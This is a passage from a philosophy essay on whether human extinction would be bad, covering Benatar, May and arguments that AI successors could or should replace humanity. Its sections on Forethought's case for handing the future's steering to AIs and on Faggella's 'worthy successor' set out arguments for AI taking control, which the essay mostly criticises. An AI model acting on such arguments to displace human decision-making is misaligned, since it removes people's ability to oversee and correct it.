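A better reply to Lenman starts from the personal reasons he accepts. If we have good reason to want successors, our grandchildren will too, and so will theirs. As long as life is going well, every generation will have reason to care whether it is the last. Lenman can still say that these reasons are not impersonal, but in practice every generation that acted on them would try to keep humanity going.

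Scheffler discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. The joke works because we don't think an end billions of years away should affect us as one next month would, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why the timing should matter.

### Benatar's case against being born

The South African philosopher David Benatar goes further than Lenman and argues that extinction would be better sooner than later. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he claims that coming into existence is always a serious harm. His main argument compares what happens if a person exists with what happens if that person never does:

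| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar says the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. So never existing avoids pain and has no disadvantage, whereas existing has both good and bad. It follows that a life of eighty blissful years and one pinprick would be worse than never existing. Benatar accepts this, though he argues separately that real lives contain far more suffering than we like to admit.

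He defends the table by pointing to beliefs it would explain. Most of us think it is wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, but not wrong to decide against creating a happy one. We feel sorry for people suffering on a distant island, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty one.

Critics object that the right-hand column judges pain and pleasure by different standards. If the absence of pleasure is not bad, since nobody misses it, then the absence of pain should not be good, since nobody feels relieved. If absent pain is good because pain would have been worse, then absent pleasure should be bad, because pleasure would have been better. On either standard, a life with enough pleasure could be worth starting.

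Benatar could reply that using one standard leaves our beliefs about the child and the island unexplained. But Frick's work on procreation suggests another explanation, which is that our reasons to make people happy may be conditional, like our reasons to keep promises. You should keep the promises you make, but you needn't make more promises just to keep them. Similarly, if we create people, we should make sure they have good lives. This explains why it is wrong to create the miserable child and why we have no duty to create the happy one, without implying that everyone's existence is a harm. If Frick is right, the beliefs Benatar relies on show at most that we needn't prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist, not that extinction would be better.

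### The harm humans do to animals

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, an essay for the *New York Times*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) suggested that our extinction might be a tragedy but still make the world better. We would lose art, science and other things only humans can create, but we would also stop causing animals to suffer. Humans now farm and kill roughly eighty billion land animals a year, or about ten for every person alive, and most of them are chickens.

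May had in mind the kind of tragedy in which a character brings about their own downfall. The blog Delight Springs (2026) quotes a later passage in which he compares humanity with King Lear and Oedipus.

May says he would not sacrifice even one person to save Shakespeare's works. This counts against the view that Shakespeare and science are worth the harm, because if great art can't justify killing one person, it is hard to see how it could justify the suffering of billions of animals. Many people think a chicken's suffering counts for much less than a human life, but they would have to think it counts for almost nothing to ignore that many chickens.

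In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, which summarises his 2024 book *Should We Go Extinct?*, May begins by asking us to imagine that we are thinking of having a child and discover that the child would grow up to do irreparable harm. We might well decide not to have the child. May asks us to think about the future of the whole species in a similar way.

The best reply to May is that people can change. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why we should assume we will always destroy the world when we could stop. We could close factory farms and still write plays. So May needs to show that we are unlikely to change, and that the harm would outweigh whatever good came later. How people treat animals now is only weak evidence about a future that might last millions of years.

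Human extinction would not end animal suffering. Wild animals would still starve, fall ill and eat each other, and there would be no people left who might one day help them. We don't know whether people would ever help, or whether they would do more good than harm if they tried.

May's argument is also a problem for utilitarians who agree with Parfit about extinction. They have to subtract the suffering of farm animals from the happiness of future people. If farming never changed, the total might be negative, and the total view would then favour extinction.

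### Why none of this permits killing

May does not think his argument settles what people now alive should do. In a passage that the Washington Free Beacon quotes, he says he has no "final answer" to whether we should end our lives to prevent animal suffering, but that the case of future humans is "very different".

Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. People who never exist lose nothing, but people who do exist usually have an interest in staying alive, so death harms them. He therefore wants humanity to die out by ceasing to have children, and he objects to extinction by killing. He also worries about how hard life would be for the last generation, and considers whether having a few more children might be justified so that the population could shrink gradually.

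Lenman and Finneron-Burns don't support killing either. Lenman's argument is about when humanity ends, not what we may do to the people alive at the time. Finneron-Burns includes pain and death among the reasons causing extinction would be wrong, and a person-affecting view counts each of those deaths as a loss.

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if reducing suffering were all that mattered morally, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. He meant this as an objection to the view that only reducing suffering matters.

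## Could non-human successors make up for our disappearance?

Human extinction would be a smaller loss if machines carried on our science and music, and a few philosophers think that replacing us would make the world better. This is possible on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing they contain.

The essayist Rudolf L distinguishes two kinds of successionism, which need different arguments. One is the claim that humans don't need to steer the future, and the other is the claim that a world in which only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours, or better.

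Someone who wants AIs to govern a world full of people accepts only the first claim. You could accept only the second if you thought a world of happy machines would be wonderful but insisted that humans must decide whether to make way for it.

### Should the best minds be in charge?

Rudolf L has some sympathy for AI government, because our institutions consist of people, with all their weaknesses, while AIs might be provably incorruptible. He still suspects that a human should check the most important decisions, because an algorithm that adds up everyone's preferences could optimize for a poor measure of what people want. He rejects the stronger idea that humans should stop choosing and judging altogether, even about their own lives.

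An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further than he does. It recommends handing control to AIs that think about moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. With a premise about who should rule, its case runs like this:

1. Whoever would steer the future best should steer it.
2. AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, much better at making decisions, and fast enough to cope with an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly build better AIs.
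3. So AIs should steer the future.

In private life, we don't usually think that someone who would make a better decision for us has the right to make it. Your aunt might choose a better husband for you than you would, but that doesn't give her the right to choose him. In government, most of us are happy to let a central bank set interest rates, but a parliament can change the bank's instructions or abolish it. The analogy supports giving power to AIs only if we can take it back.

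The second premise is a forecast, and people would have to check it before the handover, using the judgement that the AIs are supposed to improve on. This may be possible, since patients choose surgeons without being able to operate themselves. But patients can look at how earlier patients fared, while people would have no earlier handover to look at, and a bad handover could harm everyone rather than only some of us.

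However, human control does not guarantee a good future. One of Rudolf L's readers asked what would happen if human governments tended towards tyranny, or if keeping humans in charge caused AIs to suffer on an enormous scale. That is a fair question for anyone who compares a flawed AI government with an ideal human one, but it has no bearing on whether the world would be as good without people.

### Better lives

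The best-developed argument for a world without people comes from Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It has roughly these steps:

1. We will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy, so these beings will have much better lives than we do.
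3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and effort are limited, and artificial beings would use them to produce more well-being than humans can.
5. So we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller's proposal wouldn't require anyone to die early. People would raise artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to force anyone, and he allows that people may have a right to human children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

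Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with the common belief that we shouldn't ruin the climate for a small economic gain. As with Parfit's risky energy policy, the people who suffer later would never have existed if we had chosen differently, so our choice doesn't make them worse off. Shiller thinks our mistake must therefore be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, turning down a far better future to spare ourselves a small sacrifice looks like the same mistake.

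Shiller also considers the objection that our imperfections make our lives richer, because success means little to someone who can't fail. He replies that we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, including gambling problems, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that they'll value solvency more later. Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be harder to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed than to start from scratch, and improved humans would still need a lot of farmland.

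One objection is that the world would be less diverse without us. He replies that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than people do, and that we could keep a few small human communities anyway. But he seems not to notice that if keeping those communities would sacrifice little, his argument supports a much smaller humanity rather than extinction.

Shiller says sceptics have three natural places to disagree. They can deny that we could make artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had; they can hold that something about us is irreplaceable; or they can deny that we owe future generations much. The doubt about artificial minds seems reasonable to him, but he warns that it leaves the moral question open, since a better understanding of minds could remove that doubt.

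Shiller should also be more suspicious of the condition that dying out would involve little sacrifice. That holds only if people don't much mind having no human grandchildren, and many would mind terribly. Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial children for company. That helps someone who wanted a child to love, but not someone who wanted her family or her people to continue.

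The third step also has odd implications for ordinary parents. Suppose that one family on your street raises much happier children than anyone else, and on half the money. If the only question is how to produce the best lives at a modest cost, everyone else on the street has a reason to leave parenthood to that family. Shiller can reply that they have a right to refuse, but most of us would say that having their own children isn't even ungenerous. The same argument would apply to his successors as soon as they could build something happier than themselves. He might accept that, since every replacement would be an improvement.

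### Better behaviour

Dietrich (2007), in *After The Humans Are Gone*, wants machines to replace us because we behave so badly. We are wiping out other species, and he thinks our art, science and heroism don't make up for what we do to each other. He blames evolution for much of our worst behaviour. When a new male takes over a troop of langur monkeys, he kills his predecessor's infants, and Dietrich sees a trace of the same behaviour in research that found that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse. He also argues that rape has an evolutionary origin, because it occurs in every human society and in many other animals.

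He reasons that if evolution built these vices into us, education won't remove them. He concludes that we should build "Homo sapiens 2.0", machines with our art and science but without the evolved urges, and then go extinct.

The weak step in Dietrich's argument is inferring that human evil is incurable because it evolved. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe have fallen by more than nine-tenths since the late Middle Ages, though European genes have hardly changed. Most stepfathers never hurt anybody. Other researchers have strongly disputed the evolutionary account of rape, which Dietrich treats as the only serious one. He could correctly reply that centuries of teaching have not produced a society without rape, but he needs to show that human evil outweighs everything good about us, and he only asserts it.

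Dietrich spends more time on an objection he names after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the universe seems more pointless the better we understand it. The objection is that the machines would receive a finished scientific picture of the world from us. They would never have worshipped the sun, and they might feel no awe. Without awe, they might make no art and no great discoveries, and only look after the planet for ever. Dietrich replies that the problems of philosophy would prevent this. The machines would be conscious and unable to explain why, just as we are, and their puzzlement could turn into wonder.

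His reply may be right, but in it he concedes that a world of perfectly behaved machines could still be worse than ours. So showing that machines would behave better than us isn't enough to show that they would make up for our disappearance.

### Successors as children

Moravec and Sutton both compared intelligent machines to our children. If the comparison holds, perhaps we should be as glad to be outdone by AIs as parents usually are to be outdone by their children.

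Parents usually pass on their genes and much of their culture, and they and their children usually come to love each other over many years. Machines can't inherit our genes, so any comparison with children has to rest on culture and love. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that an artificial being can count as our offspring without depending on us or growing up, but that it must be like us in certain ways. It should perceive the world much as we do and have similar concerns and plans, while being less prone to disease. By that standard, an AI that cares about nothing we care about would not be our offspring, even though we made it.

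Danaher's case for having non-human offspring builds on Scheffler's claim that our lives get much of their meaning from the people who will come after us. Tougher offspring are more likely to survive into that future. The argument works better for some kinds of work than others. A poet might keep her readers, but beings who can't get cancer have no use for a cure, so Scheffler's cancer researcher would be as badly off as if we had no successors. Danaher also says the benefit he has in mind is to people alive now, and his argument doesn't require them to stop having human children.

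The essay *Why I am not a successionist* uses a story about chimps to distinguish having descendants from being replaced. In one version, chimps slowly evolve into something cleverer, much as our own ancestors did. In the other, they raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Both versions end with clever animals in charge, but those animals are the chimps' descendants only in the first.

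The story makes the difference vivid, but it doesn't isolate the effect of descent, because sterilising the chimps would be objectionable whoever inherited the planet. To test whether descent matters by itself, we would need to imagine chimps who happily chose to stop breeding. Some readers, but not all, would still feel that the chimps had lost something.

Our descendants need not belong to our species. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, imagines environmental damage that turns our descendants into a new species. They still speak some of our languages and enjoy most of our culture, so it would be strange to say that we had gone extinct. Whether a machine could also be one of us depends partly on what we are. It might be if we are essentially minds, but it is hard to see how it could be if each of us is essentially a human organism. As Sauchelli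 observes, we need a meaning of "us" wide enough to include such descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs. A definition that included everything made by humans would be too wide, because it would include the paperclip maker.

Even if AIs were our children in every sense that matters, parents accept that their children will outlive them, but not that their children will kill them. In many countries, the law bars murderers from inheriting from their victims. Most parents wouldn't want Sutton's button for turning off a child who misbehaves, but people who worry about AI fear something much more serious than a child's ordinary misbehaviour. Parents can love a grown son and still call the police when he threatens to kill the family.

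The comparison works better for a case that one of Rudolf L's readers described. After knowing an AI for years, someone finds it so wise and compassionate that she wants it to carry on after her in place of biological children. This is much like leaving her house to an adopted child, because she knows her heir, she has chosen it freely, and nobody has died. But her choice gives her no right to hand over what belongs to other people.

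### Greater capacities

Faggella's worthy successor would have to be conscious, as well as more capable and more morally valuable than we are, and it would have to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. His word for the full range of powers that living things use to survive and grow is "potentia", which he takes from Spinoza. The reasoning behind these criteria is roughly as follows:

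1. Humans matter more than other animals because we have greater capacities.
2. An AI could exceed us by as much as we exceed other animals, or by more.
3. So it would matter more than we do.
4. So it should decide the future.

In *Joscha Bach*, a podcast interview with the cognitive scientist of that name, Faggella describes his series as a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". This joins the two claims that Rudolf L separates, since it treats an AI's moral value as entitling it to rule. But we don't normally connect moral value with power. A newborn baby matters as much as a prime minister but doesn't govern anyone, and we might let a traffic system control every junction in a city without thinking it has any moral value.

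It is also doubtful that greater capacities make a being matter more. We don't think a Nobel laureate's life counts for more than her cleaner's. One explanation is that moral status has a ceiling, so extra intelligence adds nothing once a being can think and feel as a typical adult does. If so, Faggella's successor would be our equal. If there is no ceiling, it might matter more than any of us, but it still might not be entitled to replace us. Most people think humans matter more than dogs, but hardly any think this entitles us to exterminate dogs.

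Comparing total interests raises a similar problem. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, considers the possibility that, if sentience is what counts, the interests of AIs could outweigh ours, and so could those of insects, because there are so many of them. Anyone who would give the planet to machines on these grounds has to explain why the same argument doesn't favor insects.

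Rudolf L complains that "potentia" only hides the problem he found with maximising complexity. So he turns to a more familiar subject, Faggella's essay on AI romantic partners, which recommends "muses", artificial girlfriends whose love a man would try to earn by working harder. That leaves out most of the reasons people fall in love, which raises the worry of what the theory would leave out of a whole civilisation.

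One sympathetic reader replied that potentia could mean life growing richer and more varied in ways that respect individual people, rather than a quantity to maximise. This version is much more attractive, but a successor that respected individual people would have a strong reason not to replace them.

### If it will happen anyway

Even if Sutton is right that machines will gain most of the power whatever anyone does, it doesn't follow that we should welcome this, any more than we should welcome earthquakes because we can't prevent them.

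Dietrich, too, argues that human extinction is inevitable, because more than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. This is a reasonable basis for expecting extinction eventually, but not for predicting when. Even if extinction is inevitable, we can still have reason to delay it, just as people who know they will die one day still leave a building when the fire alarm rings.

Whether our replacement is inevitable can affect where we should put our effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human future is worth 100, a future with good successors 60, and one with bad successors nothing. If machines replace us, there is a 20% chance that they will be good successors. The same effort could either make replacement one percentage point less likely or raise that 20% chance to 30%.

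| Chance of replacement | Gain from making it one point less likely | Gain from making successors better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.88 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.6 |

Even someone who much prefers a human future should work on making the successors better if replacement is very likely, and try to prevent replacement only if it is unlikely. But the choice also depends on how much prevention can achieve. If a treaty could cut the chance of replacement from 90% to 80%, that would be worth 8.8, and prevention would again be the better choice. So before giving up on prevention, we need evidence that it wouldn't work, and a general tendency for clever agents to gain power is not enough evidence.

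None of this makes replacement good. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that trying to build a worthy successor is worthwhile if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects the idea that we should choose such a successor over our own descendants because it would be better.

### Robots in reserve

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say they believe that humans collectively have great value for their own sake, and that if there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth may be all the value in the universe. They therefore think we should try to survive. But if a changing climate or an incurable virus were slowly killing us, they think we should have robots ready to preserve as much of that value as they could.

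Lavazza and Vilaça base their robot successors on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can take the place of her seriously ill daughter. Each robot would study one person's voice, memories, tastes and attachments until it could carry on in their place. We probably couldn't build billions of them, so somebody would have to choose whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people could agree on this by voting, and suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose. But people would first have to tell the algorithm what a good society looks like, and they would disagree about that too.

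These robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of what we value, because they could add to our knowledge and treat each other well. The robots might even restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution until beings like us existed again. This argument supports letting machines run an Earth that nobody experiences, but only because the alternative is an Earth with neither humans nor successors.

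An obvious difficulty is that the threat might itself be an AI. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of robots might stop a hostile superintelligence if enough were ready in time. In their view, if the robots failed, the superintelligence would still be a kind of successor because it would have learned from us. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother but had both good and bad descendants.

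Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, finds neither reply convincing. If we had friendly machines that could protect the successors from a hostile superintelligence, those machines could presumably protect us too. If we didn't, the successors would survive only if the superintelligence let them, and it would probably want the computing power they were using. Erler also doubts that the superintelligence itself would be a good successor. In the standard scenarios, it is a tool that follows its instructions perversely, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

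This reply has a small gap. Robots don't catch diseases, so they might survive an engineered plague that no friendly machine could stop in time to save us. Lavazza and Vilaça also point out that a superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident, without trying to take the world's computers. The reserve could survive that, but it would be far less likely to survive an AI that tried to take everything, which is the kind people usually fear.

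Erler also suggests that the effort might do more good if it went toward preventing extinction, including through work on AI safety. He accepts that having no plan in case prevention fails would be irresponsible, but he doubts that unconscious robots would be worth much as insurance. Few of us would want extra decades of life as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel in our sleep, and even fewer would if nobody were ever awake to read it. He thinks the case for keeping robots in reserve would be much stronger if they were conscious.

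### The plastic forest and the better forest

In Rudolf L's story of the plastic trees, a stranger asks what you like about real plants. You say that they grow, smell nice, clean the air, house insects and rustle in the wind. He promises plastic plants that do more of all of these, and accuses you of robbing future generations of "infinitely plantier plants". Rudolf L argues that we can't list everything that makes happiness, love or meaning good either, so a machine that increased whatever we did list might destroy something we left out.

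He also considers the reply that you would keep choosing the new version once you had tried it. Someone who has been given enough fentanyl will keep choosing fentanyl, but that doesn't show it is good for them.

Some readers thought he had made things too easy by choosing plastic. One of them described a forest with trees as tall as coastal redwoods, which have natural handholds for climbing, bear peaches and walnuts, and hold gardens in the soil that collects on their branches. Fireflies and glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, nothing bites you, and the bears never attack. The reader added that the forests Americans walk in today are already poor replacements, because loggers cut down almost all the original ones and a fungus nearly wiped out the American chestnut. If a forest can get worse, it can presumably also get better. Another reader said that the stranger in the story was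 right.

Rudolf L's example counts against the view that AIs must be better than us because they would have more of some quality, and the readers' example counts against the view that nothing could ever be better than what we have now. Most of the disagreement lies between these extremes, and neither example helps us tell whether a particular population of AIs would be more like the plastic trees or the peach trees.

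The comparison with forests also leaves out the people who would disappear. We can judge a new forest because we are still there to walk in it, but nobody who agreed to human extinction could check the result. The reader who imagined the better forest would be delighted if it existed somewhere and would give up some poorer forests for it, but he wanted to keep others because variety is valuable too. The same reasoning supports creating some AIs and living alongside them.

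Rudolf L's last defence is that we may protect our own place in the world just because it is ours, whichever forest is better. The same reader objected that an AI and the companies that build it could use this defence too. If everyone may pursue what they want without justifying it, the strongest will get their way, and we may not be the strongest for much longer.

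## Is preferring a human future a prejudice?

Anyone who defends humanity's place in the world just because it is ours can be accused of what Page accused Musk of. Imagine two futures with the same number of equally good lives, both reached without harming anyone. The lives are human in one future and belong to conscious machines in the other. Only that difference can explain a preference for the human future. Most of us would be appalled by someone who preferred one future to another when they differed only in people's race.

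The charge of prejudice depends on the idea of speciesism. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 while campaigning against experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). In a post for an Oxford ethics blog, Lucius Caviola notes that some philosophers consider discrimination by species a prejudice like racism or sexism. Singer thinks we should instead consider each individual's characteristics, such as whether it can suffer or is aware of itself over time. On this view, a machine would have the same claim on us as a human with the same relevant characteristics.

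Many people who dislike the idea of replacement are not guilty of this prejudice, because they doubt that the machines would be conscious or expect them to kill us. The charge applies only to people who would still prefer the human future if those concerns were resolved. Their preference might be only a tie-breaker, dropped if the machines' lives were even slightly better. Or it might be strong enough to outweigh some advantage in the machines' lives. It would have to be that strong to resist Shiller's argument that artificial beings could live much better lives than ours.

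### Refusing to be killed

Some resistance to replacement involves no partiality. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that we intercept messages from an alien fleet that plans to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have their own hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would want us to fight. He also asks whether it would have been racist for Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out.

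His explanation is that the aliens would violate our rights to life, liberty and property. These rights aren't specific to humans, because the aliens would have the same complaint if we sent a fleet to kill them. So people can refuse to be killed without claiming to matter more than their killers. The killers' happiness afterwards wouldn't justify the killing, just as a surgeon may not kill an unhappy patient to free the bed for a happier one.

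But a right to life protects only living people, so it gives no reason to object if everyone freely stopped having children and left the world to machines. Anyone who would still regret that future needs a different reason to prefer a human one.

### Loyalty without cosmic importance

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defends favouring humans on the grounds that they are more important *to us*. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking what abilities they have. Critics of speciesism often assume that people who favour humans must think humans are more important in the scheme of things. Williams replies that the universe has no point of view from which humans could be either important or insignificant.

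He then asks why self-awareness or rationality should be a better reason to care about someone than being human. If the answer is that we value these qualities, he replies that we also value humanity. If the answer is that the world is better for containing them, he thinks we are back to imagining that the universe is on our side. Singer could fairly reply that his argument doesn't require this, because pain is bad for any creature that feels it.

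Williams also doubts that anyone could take up an impartial point of view. A person who felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as their own would find it unbearable, and would destroy the planet to end it. Singer replied that an impartial observer would count happiness too, and would have to be extremely pessimistic to want this. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams by arguing that no sane person who took on that much suffering would find the happiness much consolation. That may be true, but impartiality doesn't require us to feel what everyone feels, just as a judge can treat both sides fairly without sharing their pain.

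Williams ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Williams then supposes that the aliens decide our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never get better until they remove us.

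Williams argues that people who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with the aliens, though he doesn't say the aliens would be right. These people couldn't rule out that any reluctance they felt was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

The story is a serious problem for utilitarians, who can't rule out in advance that removing us would have the best results. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks it is wrong for anyone to kill the innocent, because that principle is impartial and the aliens would be breaking it. To test whether loyalty matters by itself, we can imagine that the aliens only want to persuade us to die out. Someone loyal to humanity would still object, even though an impartial person might not.

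### Could a racist say the same?

Williams compares loyalty to our species with a people's loyalty to its culture, and admits that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence. But he sees a difference between favouring humans and favouring a race. When racists had to justify themselves, they invented claims about the intelligence or morals of the people they oppressed. We don't seem to need any such claim to justify favouring somebody because they are human.

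Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist then at Oxford, wrote the most detailed reply to Williams. As Grau reports it, Savulescu thinks the difference Williams saw between racism and favouring humans is only an accident of history, because racists could stop making excuses and simply say that race is what counts. He also argues that species membership depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom, and that neither has moral significance in itself. Savulescu is right that a prejudice doesn't become respectable when people stop trying to justify it. Williams had conceded that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference he saw.

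Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that we don't care about species. Grau replies that it shows only that we don't care about the biologist's idea of a species. The everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and our silicon neighbours would still count as human in that sense.

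This is a good reply, but it is risky to use in an argument against machine successors. If our neighbours can be human even though they are made of silicon, some future AIs might be human too. Loyalty to humanity would then give us no reason to prefer one future over the other.

Machines also weaken another of Williams's arguments, because they can argue with us. He says the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since they can't ask us for reasons or answer back. A white man who thought that was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced, so Williams concludes that favouring humans over animals is not like racism. He saw that clever aliens would raise "an altogether new sort of question" for the human prejudice, and AIs that had interests of their own would raise it too.

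Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a better basis for partiality. If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, most people think you may save your brother. But it would be wrong to save one stranger instead of two because he is the same race as you. The difference may be that brothers have a valuable relationship, which people don't have just by sharing a race.

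Pugh and colleagues suggest that being human could be more like having a brother. Humans share with each other, and with no other species, a long history in which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. But they don't think this can justify very much. If you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kind and intelligent alien from the burning building, they think you must save the alien. If the human is conscious too, they think you may save the human.

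On this view, we may favour humans only after giving all persons, human or not, what we owe them, so partiality does little more than break ties. Even a tie-breaker needs a good reason, because a lifeguard who always chose the white swimmer when all else was equal would still be racist. Pugh and colleagues admit that their reason may not be good enough, and that partiality for humanity might be as bad as racism. Shared history is at least a better reason than shared chromosomes, but AIs that had learned from centuries of human writing, unlike aliens, might claim some of that history as their own.

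### A loss for us

The philosopher Nicholas Agar doesn't need to say that the human future is better for everyone. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against "radical enhancement", which would give people abilities far beyond anything humans now have. John Danaher set out the argument on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), roughly as follows:

1. We should promote or honour our own values.
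2. Some experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who aren't human.
4. So their experiences and ways of living may have no value for us.
5. So we should not pursue radical enhancement.

If this argument works against enhanced people, it should work at least as well against machines. Suppose our successors never age, have no childhood, and can copy everything they know into a new mind in a second. Bringing up a child, which many people think is the best thing they ever did, would mean nothing to them. They might be no worse off, but the world would have lost something precious to us.

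Agar responds to the comparison with racism by arguing that racists harm people who exist, whereas people who decide not to create posthumans harm nobody. The difference is important, but it doesn't make the attitude innocent. A man who hoped that no more Jewish children would be born would be an antisemite even if he never acted on that hope. Agar's argument would also no longer apply once the machines existed.

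Danaher also asks why we shouldn't switch perspectives if the new way of life has no value from ours but plenty from another. Agar replies that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than those between cultures, but he still has to show that becoming posthuman crosses a boundary that matters. He could also borrow Carlsmith's reply to Hanson about the ancient Greeks and argue that we have no reason to switch just because we would be happy with our new values afterward.

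Agar's step from "may" to "should not" is weaker. He relies on the precautionary principle, which says roughly that we should avoid a policy that might lead to something very bad, even if it probably won't. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the principle gives little guidance until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be and how strong the evidence must be. The principle can also support enhancement. Savulescu has argued elsewhere that we may need to enhance people morally to stop a small group from destroying humanity, and in that case the dangerous policy would be not to enhance.

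### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value it has.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful *Eve* only by destroying *David*. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. Similarly, a family could refuse to put down a slow old dog to make room for a livelier puppy. Cohen thought we have reason to preserve human beings both because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He didn't want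 to remove all our faults, because he thought some of them help make us the creatures we cherish.

Cohen's first reason is probably the best answer to the charge of speciesism, because it isn't partial to humans. An alien could think humanity worth keeping, just as someone who isn't Italian can think *David* worth keeping. If machines had already built a flourishing civilisation, Cohen's principle would give us a reason not to replace it with ours. A racist can't use the principle either, because it protects every existing people.

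The principle is controversial. Philosophy Etc (2008) accepts that we wouldn't swap the people we love for strangers we would get on with even better, but suggests that love may distort our preferences, even if we are lucky that it does. Other critics suspect that the principle reflects an ordinary bias towards whatever we are used to. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, says that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable.

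Another example from Pugh and colleagues supports the idea that history matters. Suppose Michelangelo had enough material to make *Eve* without touching *David*, but then thought of a better statue that he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Losing *Eve*, which nobody has had time to love, seems much less bad than losing *David*. If so, Cohen may be wrong about why we should keep things. But humanity has plenty of history, so people who prefer the explanation based on history would still have a reason to keep humanity.

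It is harder to say what we should preserve. Everyone now alive will be dead in two hundred years even if humanity survives, so a reason to preserve existing people is not a reason to have grandchildren. Cohen's principle has to apply to humanity as something that outlasts its members, as a language can outlast its speakers. Even then, it is a reason against replacing humanity, not against creating machines to live alongside us.

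### A line of one's own

Rudolf L's defence doesn't depend on winning any of these arguments. He holds that people may keep their place in the world and pass it on to their descendants just because it is theirs. We usually treat families this way. A couple who want a baby don't have to show that it will be happier or more useful than anyone else's. But not everybody cares about having descendants. One of Rudolf L's readers said he wanted to go on living, but felt no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to machines, because neither would be "us". When another reader asked whether he would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, he answered that he didn't plan to have children and would rather work on other things, including robots. The defence allows for him too, because people who are entitled to continue their line can also choose to end it.

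One objection is that AIs and AI companies could use this defence too. The best reply is that a right everyone shares also limits what each of us can do with it. Your right to raise children doesn't let you stop your neighbours from raising theirs. So a company couldn't use this right to justify building something that would end everyone else's line. An AI whose interests counted morally might have a right to continue its own line, but not to take away what we need to continue ours.

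The reader who raised the objection expected a reply like this, and pointed out that machines might displace us without violating anyone's property rights. They could earn more than people and outbid them for land and energy, until hardly anyone could afford to raise a child and human family lines ended. Rudolf L's defence therefore works better against conquest than against competition. Protecting people from competition would probably require laws that reserved some land and energy for them, and we would have to justify those laws to everyone they excluded, which could one day include the machines.

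### How much better would the successors have to be?

None of these philosophers says exactly how much better a non-human future would have to be before we should prefer it, but invented numbers can show how much their defences differ. Suppose a human future contains 100 units of well-being, and we could reach a future of non-human successors without killing anyone.

| Reason to prefer the human future | Successors' well-being needed to overcome it |
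|---|---|
| Partiality only breaks ties | Just over 100 |
| Losing humanity counts as an extra loss of 50, in the spirit of Cohen | Over 150 |
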